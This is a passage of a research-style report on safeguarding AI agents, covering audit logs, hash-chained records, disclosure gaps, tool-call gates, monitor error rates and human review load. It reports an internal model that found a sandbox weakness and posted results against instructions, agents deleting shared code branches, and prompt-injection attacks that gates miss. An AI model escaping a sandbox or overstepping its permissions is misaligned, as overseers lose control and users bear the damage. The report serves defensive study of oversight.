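*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from experience, describes how an agent can also lose a written grant of permission when it condenses its memory. For example, a supplier might write that it has a new bank account, and the agent might store this with a note to check with the finance department before using it. If a later summary keeps the account number but drops the note, the record is still accurate but carries more authority than the supplier's message deserved, and rereading the summary won't reveal the mistake.

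An outside check has a related weakness, because someone has to tell it what the user wants. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an agent renting a flat. The user lets it pay a holding deposit and send the required application documents. After it pays, the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. The security system correctly blocks the agent from sending them, so the application fails and the user loses the deposit. Every action stayed within the permissions, but the user is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Li and Zhao would call this a failure of competence, but their outside program lacks the reliable record of the user's intentions that it would need to detect it.

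Li and Zhao say they have not solved the problem of expressing authority for open-ended tasks. For now, an outside check can enforce the parts of a grant of authority that can be written as rules, such as a payment limit or a list of approved recipients. The model still has to judge which details belong in a reply to a customer. This supports adding outside checks while keeping the model's own defences.

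### What developers disclose about agents

If safety depends partly on the tools, memory and permissions around a model, a buyer needs test results for the whole agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for such results in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They selected 30 agents from 95 candidates, choosing widely used or commercially important ones that could pursue general tasks with limited supervision. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers, as of 31 December 2025, but did not test the agents.

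The paper found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. The paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent counts only two agents with dedicated system cards, so the number depends somewhat on what qualifies.

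A widely repeated version of the finding is that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy and only four of those disclosed safety evaluations of the agent. The figure of 13 is not in the paper's main text. It comes from *Further Details*, a page on the AI Agent Index's website, which names the four but does not list the 13 or explain the cut-off for "frontier levels". The paper does rate autonomy on a five-level scale, from agents whose user directs each step to agents whose user only observes, and places browser agents at the top two levels.

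In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that safety-critical behaviours "emerge from the planning, tools, memory, and policies of the agent itself". The Index involved no experiments, so it doesn't prove this. It does show that, at the end of 2025, buyers of most of these agents had no published safety results to consult, though it can't distinguish developers that tested their agents privately from those that never tested them. Practice may have improved since then, as OpenAI's appendix on its dots agents suggests.

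Agents are harder to make safe when several companies share the work of building them. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a service that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. Only the customer is in a position to test the finished agent, and the customer may know the least about how models fail.

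### More tools that act

The authority argument matters more as agents go beyond reading and summarising. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) measured that change through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein, at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from public servers and sorted them into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

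Action tools grew from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Stein's data on 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. The data exclude private tools inside companies, and Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools once they were downloaded. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the trend may be a poor guide to hospitals or banks. The figures show that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but they don't measure how much of what agents do is action.

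Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These tools are harder to govern with a simple permission, because the same permission to click a mouse lets an agent open a calendar or make a payment. Most action tools supported work of medium consequence, but Stein found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions.

New tools can also reach users before the model's developer offers them. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI did in August. A test that covered only official tools would have missed tools that some users had already connected. Stein's account of risk partly supports both views, because it holds that the model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave and the tools determine whether that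 misbehaviour can do damage.

### Where the two views part

Few people on either side would abandon the other's work entirely. They disagree about how much protection each kind of work can provide, and that depends on several questions of fact:

1. Can an investigator reconstruct what an agent did? Checking an action against a grant after the event requires a record of both. If the logs omit an approval or the document that misled the agent, the agent-first approach loses much of its force.
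2. Can a check outside the model stop a harmful action, or a monitor notice it soon enough, without too many delays and false alarms? The model-first view expects these safeguards to weaken as models improve.
3. Do an agent's actions reveal enough, or must someone read its reasoning as well? A model with a bad aim might pursue it through actions that are each within its authority.
4. Did records and alarms work in the agent incidents of 2026? Laboratory results cannot show whether staff had the right logs or responded to a warning.
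5. Can people outside the company tell which agent acted, and for whom? The customer whose data leaked has only the email, and neither a better model nor a better internal log helps them unless they can trace it.
6. Do outside examiners find failures that a company's own staff miss or leave unreported? The answer affects who should see the records and what rules should govern their access.

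## Can an agent's actions be reconstructed afterwards?

An investigator can reconstruct most of what an agent did if the scaffold recorded it, and much less otherwise. Someone therefore has to decide before an incident which facts an investigation will need, keep the records long enough, and protect them from changes.

### How a trace represents a run

Many agent-logging tools use the trace format of OpenTelemetry, the software-monitoring project mentioned earlier. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. As *A^2E* (2026) explains, a span has a start time, an end time, a status and details of the context. Spans from the same run share an identifier, and each one points to its parent, the operation that led to it. The email agent's run might produce these spans, among others:

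| Span | Parent | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | None | The employee's request, the agent's version |
| 2. Model call | 1 | The full context, the model's output |
| 3. Tool call | 2 | The database query, the record it returned |
| 4. Memory access | 1 | The note retrieved, the date someone wrote it |
| 5. Hand-off | 1 | The task passed to a second agent, that agent's identity |
| 6. Policy check | 1 | The draft, the rule applied, the decision |
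| 7. Approval | 1 | Who approved, what they saw, their answer |
| 8. Tool call | 1 | The email as sent, the mail server's reply |

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of how to locate faults in agent runs, collected traces with tens to a few hundred spans each. It recorded memory access, hand-offs and safety-check decisions as separate kinds of span, on the grounds that model and tool calls alone are not enough for a diagnosis.

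Hand-offs between agents are easy to lose track of. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each one twice, when one agent sends the task and when the other receives it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a deployed system of five agents in which each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join several logs to follow a request. This would be easier if each agent passed the trace's identifier along with the task.

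Developers also have to choose how much text to store. The multi-agent logging system in *Observability and Fault Injection* can save a short preview of a prompt and its hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator can use the hash to check whether a copy of the prompt matches the original, but can't recover the full prompt from it if nobody kept a copy.

Even a full trace does not show every cause. The parent links show which operation started which, and in that sense *A^2E* is right to describe them as showing the causal organisation of a run. But a trace does not record what each step relied on, as Nian and colleagues point out. When the email agent wrote its draft, the context contained both the customer's record and the outside service's reply. The trace includes both, but an investigator has to compare the texts to work out which one supplied the leaked sentence.

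An agent may also fail many steps after the cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an out-of-date memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. Standard spans don't record how fresh a memory is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agents, says that general trace formats also don't fully capture retrieved passages, the reasons for tool calls or messages between agents.

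### From AgentOps to a common format

In *AgentOps*, Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) made an early attempt to list what developers should trace in an agent. They searched GitHub and Google for tools that could monitor or trace agents, and reported finding 17, although their table names only 16. All offered tracing, but only four were specifically for agents, and the rest were for language model applications in general. Dong and colleagues concluded that most existing tools focused on model statistics and prompt management and gave little support for tracing goals, plans and tools.

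*AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework, summarises an earlier taxonomy for tracing agents as a hierarchy of spans for reasoning, planning, workflows, tasks, tools and model calls. The taxonomy suits developers who want to find faults, but Nian and colleagues note that it included no way to assign responsibility or protect the record from changes.

OpenTelemetry has since been working on shared names for these spans and their fields, so that one company's software can read another's traces. In March 2025 the names still mainly covered model calls, according to *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025). Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that later additions include spans for retrieving documents and running workflows, and conventions for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.

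By April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covered creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool, but had no separate span for a person's approval or for memory access. The project moved the conventions to their own repository in June. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that by August they also covered planning, but still had "Development" status and no official release.

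Developers can still record an approval by adding their own field. But an outside auditor's software won't recognise that field without some translation, and a developer who follows only the standard may never think to add it.

### The five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

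Here *s* is the action under examination and *c* is the context in which it happened. The term *ν* is the finding that the action complied with a rule or violated it, *r* is whoever or whatever was responsible, and *σ* is the protection on the record. Each part of the verdict needs its own condition:

- Action recoverability: the record shows what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
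- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the phases around the action, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs.
- Policy checkability: the record contains the facts needed to apply the rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can follow the chain from the program that carried out the action back to the person who asked for it.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor can tell whether anyone has changed the record.

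A log can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. It might list every database query but omit the data the agent requested, or show who sent an email while anyone in the IT department can edit the entry.

Suppose the email agent takes 40 steps that the company's rules cover, and 36 of them appear in the log. The four missing steps are the first attempt to send the email, the policy check that blocked it, the request for approval and the approver's answer.

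The action coverage rate is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log. If 36 of 40 steps appear, the rate is 0.90. Record fidelity measures how complete those 36 entries are. Suppose reconstructing a step requires five fields: the tool, its inputs, its output, the time and the caller. If 24 entries have all five and 12 have only the tool and the time, record fidelity is (24 × 1 + 12 × 2/5) / 36, or 0.80.

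The log records six of the run's eight phases, because the blocked attempt and the approval left no entries. The company has five rules for the agent. One requires approval for any email containing customer data, and another requires the approver to be someone other than the employee who made the request. The log has no approval field, so an auditor can check compliance with only the other three, which concern database queries, recipients and the outside service.

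| Condition | Metric | Calculation for the email agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate | 36 of 40 steps recorded | 0.90 |
| Action recoverability | Record fidelity | 28.8 / 36 | 0.80 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage | 6 of 8 phases visible | 0.75 |
| Lifecycle coverage | Gap burden | Steps in the two missing phases | 4 steps |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate | 3 of 5 rules decidable | 0.60 |
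| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness | 24 of 40 steps traced back to the employee | 0.60 |
| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength, from 0 to 3 | Anyone with database access can edit the log | 0 |

A deployer sets a threshold for each of these seven metrics, and a run counts as auditable only if it meets every threshold. Three further metrics measure how well an audit works but don't affect whether the run counts as auditable: the delay before a violation becomes detectable from the record, the average length of the responsibility chains recovered, and the time it takes to verify the record's integrity.

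### Why one missing field matters so much

The approval rules illustrate the paper's main formal result. If a field needed to apply a rule is missing from every relevant entry, the outcome is ⊥, meaning undecidable from the record, because the rule cannot be applied without that field.

The company could therefore log ten times as many events and still be unable to show that it followed its approval rules. Adding one field would remove the obstacle for both rules. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it is useful for designing logs because it suggests starting with the rules and listing the fields each one needs.

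The result holds in one direction only. A log can have a field for approval and still leave the auditor unable to decide whether an email complied, because the field may be filled in for one email and missing for the next. The result also applies only to the particular record being examined. A message in the approver's inbox may still show whether the email was approved.

The framework has two larger limitations. First, several metrics compare the log with what really happened. We know there were 40 steps in the example only because it is invented. An investigator with only the log would see 36 entries and have no reason to suspect that four steps were missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for lifecycle phases, where a missing phase may have gone unrecorded or may never have happened.

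The coverage metrics are therefore most useful in test runs, where engineers can keep a second, independent record. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that commercial tools mostly record what the developer has set the application to report. It also describes a system that monitors the agent from outside, through the operating system's kernel, and matches the activity it records there with the traffic to the model. Such a system could detect a file deletion by a script that the agent started but the scaffold never logged.

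The other limitation is that the framework covers only structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields. The recipient complains that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have, and whether a detail belonged in the reply is often a matter of judgement. A good record would give the auditor the email, the request and the customer's file, but a person would still have to decide. Nian and colleagues list rules that require such judgement as an open problem.

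### Can anyone change the record?

The integrity scale has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, hashes link the entries in a chain, and at level 3 the system also signs them digitally.

In a hash chain, the program calculates a link for each entry from the entry's text and the previous link: *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁). In a simplified version, each entry has a code number, and the program adds three times the previous link to that number and keeps the last two digits as the new link. If someone changes the second entry from "blocks the draft" to "passes the draft", its code changes from 25 to 31.

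| Entry | Code | Original link | Link after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the customer's record | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Policy check blocks the draft | 25 | 61 | 67 |
| 3. Agent sends the email | 40 | 23 | 41 |

The stored links are still 61 and 23, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same SHA-256 hash.

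Someone who can edit the whole log can also replace 61 and 23 with 67 and 41, and the chain will be consistent again. A digital signature prevents this as long as the forger doesn't have the signing key. The log's keeper can also deposit the latest link with an outside party, who can later check whether it has changed. Without either defence, someone could also delete the third entry and leave a shorter chain that looks sound.

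None of this proves the log is complete. If the scaffold never recorded the blocked draft, the chain would run from the first entry straight to the email, with links 12 and 76, and every check would pass. The auditor would need another source, such as the policy checker's own log, to find the gap.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest. If the company holds the key, it can sign a false entry, or rewrite the log and sign it again. Regular deposits with an outsider limit how far back the company can rewrite the log without detection, but they can't stop it from writing something false in the first place. Nian and colleagues explain that signing an old log has a similar weakness, because the signature can't rule out changes made before the log was signed.

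A signed log is still much better evidence than an editable table, though for these reasons it is important to be precise about what it establishes. Signed logs are also practical to produce. Aegis, a gate that checks tool calls before they run, writes signed and chained records as it works.

### How auditable are existing agents?

Nian and colleagues looked for evidence in an archived scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% fell under tool misuse, where a tool accepts input from the model without checking it.

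The scan measures security rather than auditability, and it didn't calculate any of the framework's metrics. The two are related, because an attacker who can run commands through an agent may also be able to falsify its records. But a project could have an excellent log or none at all, however many known weaknesses it has.

The 617 findings are also somewhat uncertain, because the scanner placed only 134 of them, or 22%, in its highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, a later version of the tool produced 680 findings and then automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of these came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects. Still, the OpenClaw scan makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the 617 findings as a lower bound.

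The six projects are also not a good sample of what companies run. For example, MLAgentBench is a benchmark, and Generative Agents is a simulation of human behaviour. Commercial products may have better or worse internal records.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the scanner, Aegis and the recovery method described below all come from the same research group. They also say they have not yet carried out a complete audit, which would measure all five conditions on one deployed system. The framework is a convincing account of what an auditor needs, and its value doesn't depend on the scan. It is unknown how many deployed agents meet its five conditions.

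### Who should record what, and how long it lasts

The agent's developer and its deployer share responsibility for producing a good record. The developer writes the scaffold, so only the developer can make it log the inputs, parameters, outputs and outcome of every tool call, along with the reasoning behind those calls, including plans the agent rejected. The developer can also give users a readable list of what the agent did on their behalf, which might have let the employee notice the bad email before the recipient did.

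The deployer knows the company's rules and who can approve what, so it should choose which fields to log and how long to keep them. It should also restrict access to the log, protect it from changes and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is in the best position to keep one trace across all of them.

Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" that would make this division easier to manage. On the card, a developer would disclose which actions and phases the system records, which rules a program can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the record and what happens if logs go missing. A deployer could compare the card with its own rules before buying the agent, and would discover the missing approval field before a complaint rather than after one.

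Companies often misjudge which logs they have. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who handles complex incidents at the security company LevelBlue, discussed "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of AI tools without the company's approval. She said her team had often asked for logs and heard back three days later that the company couldn't find them or had never stored them.

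Systems start overwriting old log entries as soon as an incident happens. According to Wityak, firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to be overwritten first, although they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when. This account is based on one incident responder's experience and gives no figures, and companies that call in incident responders may have worse records than most. A legal minimum retention period doesn't help if the company never recorded the event.

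Hosting platforms can also limit what can be reconstructed. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, examined Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents, in the first quarter of 2026. Developers who hosted agents there could retrieve only recent logs and could not search them. A deployer on such a platform would need to keep copying the logs elsewhere so that an auditor could examine them months later.

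### Finding the step that went wrong

With a complete trace, an investigator still has to find the mistake. Researchers use Who&When, a benchmark of records from failed multi-agent runs, to test how well language models can do this. Each record is labelled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three search methods. The model reads the whole record at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly narrows the search to half of what remains.

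| Search method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure was the worst at finding the step where the error occurred. Even the method most accurate at finding the step was right only about a quarter of the time, which is too low for a company to assign blame based on an automated diagnosis. Newer or more capable models may do better, so these scores are a poor guide to the limits of the approach. They do show that a company can have the full record and still not know what went wrong.

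The scoring is also strict because it accepts only one decisive step. If the database returned too many fields and the model then failed to leave out the extra ones, two people could reasonably disagree about which step caused the leak.

Some 2026 work avoids that disagreement by creating the faults deliberately. The logging system in *Observability and Fault Injection* can introduce a fault into a tool call, a model call or a message between agents, and mark the affected span. *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes such marks before it gives the trace to a fault detector, so the detector has to find a fault that the researchers already know about. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, particularly if the natural one began with a misleading memory many steps earlier.

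### When the logs are gone

Sometimes only the agent's output survives. An employee might paste text from several agents into a report without recording which agent wrote which part. Nian, Cao and colleagues developed a way to recover that information by hiding a signal in the text as the agents write it.

A language model writes by scoring each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. This method gives every agent a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others. The pattern of changes also depends on the preceding tokens, and a reader wouldn't notice it. In tests with a small Llama model, the changes made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on two sets of arithmetic and mathematics problems.

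An auditor who holds all the keys can then calculate how well each token *j* fits the pattern of each agent *a*, written *x*ⱼ(*a*). One token reveals very little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. The auditor marks a boundary where the highest average shifts from one agent to another.

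In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that used no hidden signal, and only compared the text with samples typical of each agent, got 72.9% to 76.6% right. Older watermarking methods adapted to the same task reached up to 84.2%.

The researchers also tried the method on Who&When, after removing the agents' names from the records. The task was to name the agent at fault, so the results aren't comparable with the token figures. The model named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden signal, and in at most 4.2% without it. When the names were intact, it named the right agent in 33.1% to 54.2% of cases.

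The last comparison is biased in the method's favor. A model can hardly name the right agent from a record that contains no names, whereas an auditor with the keys at least has a list of candidates. If there were four candidates, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The comparison has no random-guessing baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 21.5% to 24.5% reflects useful evidence.

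The scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. The step-by-step search with the signal scored 37.0% when the researchers scrambled the boundaries between messages instead of removing names, but only 33.1% on undamaged records.

The method also needs every agent to use its key from the start. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against deliberate attempts to remove or forge it. In the email case, the method might confirm which agent wrote the message, but it could not recover the database query, the blocked draft or the approval, because none of them left any text in the email.

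## Can harmful actions be stopped or noticed in time, and at what cost?

Good records help the company explain the leaked email, but they don't prevent the leak. To prevent it, the company has to remove the agent's ability to send such emails, check each email before it leaves, or notice the problem while someone can still intervene. Restrictions make an agent less useful. Checks and monitors let it do more, but they use computing power and raise false alarms that someone has to deal with.

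### The case for restricting agents

Suppose the company lets the email agent read only the record of the customer who wrote in, runs it in a sandbox with no general internet access, and requires a person's approval before the agent sends any email. Security engineers call the first measure least privilege, because the program gets only the access its task requires.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like the open-source assistant OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine four properties. They read content from strangers, act without asking permission, accept plug-ins, and often have access to files and passwords. An engineer could manage any one of these, but together they let a hidden instruction in a web page lead to an action on the user's computer. Removing one property can prevent this. For example, if an agent reads web pages but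 can only write drafts, a hidden instruction can at worst produce a bad draft.

Restrictions also work without anyone having to recognise harm. An agent with no access to a payment system cannot make a payment, whether an attacker deceived it, it misread the request or it has a harmful aim of its own. Li and colleagues point out that much of the danger involves no attacker. An agent with the user's full privileges can misunderstand a vague request and delete the wrong files, and a filter for malicious instructions would not catch this because there are none. They present a design framework rather than experimental results, but this point hardly depends on experiments.

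A company can also work out the worst case in advance. If a purchasing agent can make at most ten payments a day of up to £200 each, it cannot lose more than £2,000 a day as long as the limits hold. A monitor that catches 95% of bad payments does not cap the loss in this way, because the payments it misses may be the largest.

An agent can still do most of the work when its actions are restricted. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage servers, in which every tool that can take an action is paired with one that can only propose it. A proposed change goes into a version history, ordinary software applies it, and engineers can undo it later. This works better for settings and files than for emails, because nobody can take back a sent email.

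### What restrictions leave uncovered

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) reply in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that restrictions assume someone can predict the failures, while monitoring is for the ones nobody predicted. The objection holds for a list of forbidden actions, but less so for a list of permitted ones, which also blocks actions nobody thought of.

An agent can still do harm through the actions it is permitted, such as reading records and sending messages in the case of the email agent. The company can restrict these actions further, for instance by hiding some fields of the record, but if it restricts them too much, the agent can no longer answer the customer.

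Restrictions can also fail because the software that enforces them has flaws. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work on its own for long periods. It was told to post some results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then used it to post the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped at the same obstacle. The sandbox's designers had foreseen attempts to reach the outside world, but this one still succeeded. A company that relies on a sandbox therefore also needs a way to detect when it fails.

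Monitoring in turn depends on restrictions, because an alarm prevents harm only if the harm takes longer than the response. If the company holds outgoing mail for half an hour, a monitor that takes 20 minutes can prevent the leak.

### A gate on every tool call

A gate is a compromise between the two approaches. It leaves the agent with broad powers but checks each tool call before it runs. The gate has to check the call's inputs as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a service run. Setting the number to zero shuts the service down, and a list of approved tools would not prevent that.

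Aegis, the gate mentioned earlier for its signed logs, works this way. When the model produces a call, Aegis extracts all the text from the call's inputs, including text nested inside other fields. It scans that text for signs of risk and compares the call with the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve or reject. For the email agent, a rule could hold every message that contains customer data, so that the approver sees the text before it is sent.

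Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before any took effect. The attacks covered seven categories from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software security risks, and included prompt injection and data theft. Aegis also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. An agent that makes 40 tool calls would finish about a third of a second later, not counting any time spent waiting for a person.

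The delay is the most certain of these results. The gate stopped all 48 attacks, but a gate that missed 6% of attacks would still do so about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a miss rate of that size. The six false flags in 500 harmless calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%. Both calculations assume that the samples were drawn at random from the calls the gate would receive in use. However, the researchers chose the attacks, and a real attacker could study the gate and design a call to pass it. The harmless calls were mostly simple ones, such as database queries and file reads, and ordinary emails and payments may be harder to classify. Nian and colleagues claim only that such gates are practical to build and run, and the results support that.

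*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, describes another gate, Agent-Sentry, which learns an agent's usual patterns of action from its past runs. A classifier compares each new sequence of actions with those patterns, fixed rules check sensitive values, and a language model reviews the unclear cases. According to the survey, Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

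The error rates on harmless work, 4.9% for Agent-Sentry and 1.2% for Aegis, are not directly comparable because the first is for whole runs and the second is for single calls. If each call had an independent 1.2% chance of a false flag, a run of 40 calls would have a 38% chance of at least one (1 − 0.988⁴⁰). Errors tend to cluster in practice, so the real share would probably be lower, but a buyer still needs to know whether a vendor's rate is per run or per call.

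Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier acts as a gate, checking each tool call instead of asking the user for approval. The classifier adds a small number of tokens to each call. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and teams, while large organisations still had to switch it on. Anthropic also keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did more than the user intended, such as deleting branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction.

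The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's own tests of the two-stage gate. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a harder test, whose designers placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things it wasn't.

| Gate | Harmful cases | Share stopped | Harmless cases | Share wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 curated attacks | 100% | 500 calls | 1.2% |
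| Agent-Sentry | Injections in two benchmarks | 94.3% | Runs in the same benchmarks | 4.9% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic's test | 52 real overeager actions | 83% | 10,000 real calls | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, harder test | 142 unauthorised actions | 19% | 111 authorised actions | 19.8% |

The last two rows describe the same product. BestHub argues that the results don't contradict each other, since one test uses cases from real work and the other probes the boundary of the user's permission. Even so, a gate's score on one set of cases is a poor guide to its score on another. Part of the difference may be chance, because 17% of 52 is about nine missed actions, and the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%.

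Simple filters can miss most adversarial prompts. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate with six layers. One layer searches for known attack patterns in a few millionths of a second, but on its own it caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts. Calls that pass this filter therefore go through a slower classifier and then the deployer's own rules.

### When harmful calls are rare

Harmful cases may make up a tenth or a half of a test set, but they are far less common in ordinary use. At the same error rates, a flag in ordinary use is therefore more likely to be a false alarm.

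Imagine a large company whose agents make one million tool calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its gate catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1.2% of the other 999,900. That makes 11,999 false flags, or about 12,000. The share of flags that are correct is

100 / (100 + 11,999) ≈ 0.8%

So fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a harmful call, even though the gate catches every harmful call and correctly passes nearly 99% of harmless ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. The company would also need a much larger test to confirm such a rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, it would have to run about 30,000 harmless calls without a false flag.

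The figure of 100 harmful calls is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the company were under attack and 1% of its calls were harmful, the same gate would correctly flag 10,000 calls and wrongly flag 11,880, so almost half of its flags would be correct. A gate can therefore be very useful on an agent exposed to attack, but nearly useless as a source of alarms when harmful calls are rare.

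### What a second check changes

The company could run a second check on only the calls the first one flagged. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes. In the ideal case, the second check also has a 1.2% false positive rate, errs independently of the first and catches every harmful call. It would then reduce the 11,999 false flags to 144.

In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a harmless database query because it contains the word "delete". On real traffic, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage gate wrongly flagged 8.5% of calls, while the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the false flags. But the second stage also cleared about 11% of the correct flags, which raised the share of real overeager actions that the gate missed from 6.6% to 17%.

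The last row of the table below applies those proportions to the imagined company. It assumes that the second check would produce the same proportions on flags from Aegis as Anthropic's second stage did on flags from its first stage. Nobody has tested this assumption.

| Checks | Harmful calls still flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 of 100 | 11,999 | 0.8% |
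| Second check, independent and without misses | 100 of 100 | 144 | 41% |
| Second check, with Anthropic's proportions | 89 of 100 | 565 | 14% |

With Anthropic's proportions, the company handles about 95% fewer flags, but 11 harmful calls a day now go ahead. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the calls do. It probably is for a coding agent whose mistakes an engineer can usually reverse. For an agent that makes payments, the company might prefer more interruptions, at least for payments above a certain amount.

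### The people who review the flags

Someone has to review the remaining flags. If each flag takes two minutes, reviewing those from the single check would take about 400 hours a day, or 50 people working eight-hour shifts. The more realistic version of the second check reduces this to about 22 hours, or three people.

Even with enough staff, reviewers would learn to stop paying attention. With the single check, a reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a similar problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres.

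The same habit makes approval a weaker restriction. An employee who must approve every step of a long task will soon approve without reading, and Anthropic describes auto mode partly as a response to users who don't want to be interrupted. Approval works better when it is limited to a few important steps, such as a large payment, because those requests are unusual enough to get the person's attention.

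Reviewers also need to understand the subject matter. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to check new clients. If a monitor flags a decision as a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, and skill at sorting alerts doesn't help much with that. The reviewer also needs a rule to apply. Chetan Arora, a computer scientist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations never write that boundary down.

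### Cheap checks first

Checking every action with a capable model can cost a large fraction of what the agent itself costs. The usual way to save money is tiered monitoring, in which a cheap check looks at everything and passes only suspicious activity to an expensive one. If the cheap check adds a fraction *a* to the cost of running the model, the expensive one adds *b* wherever it runs, and a share *p* of activity reaches it, the total overhead is

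*a* + *p* × *b*

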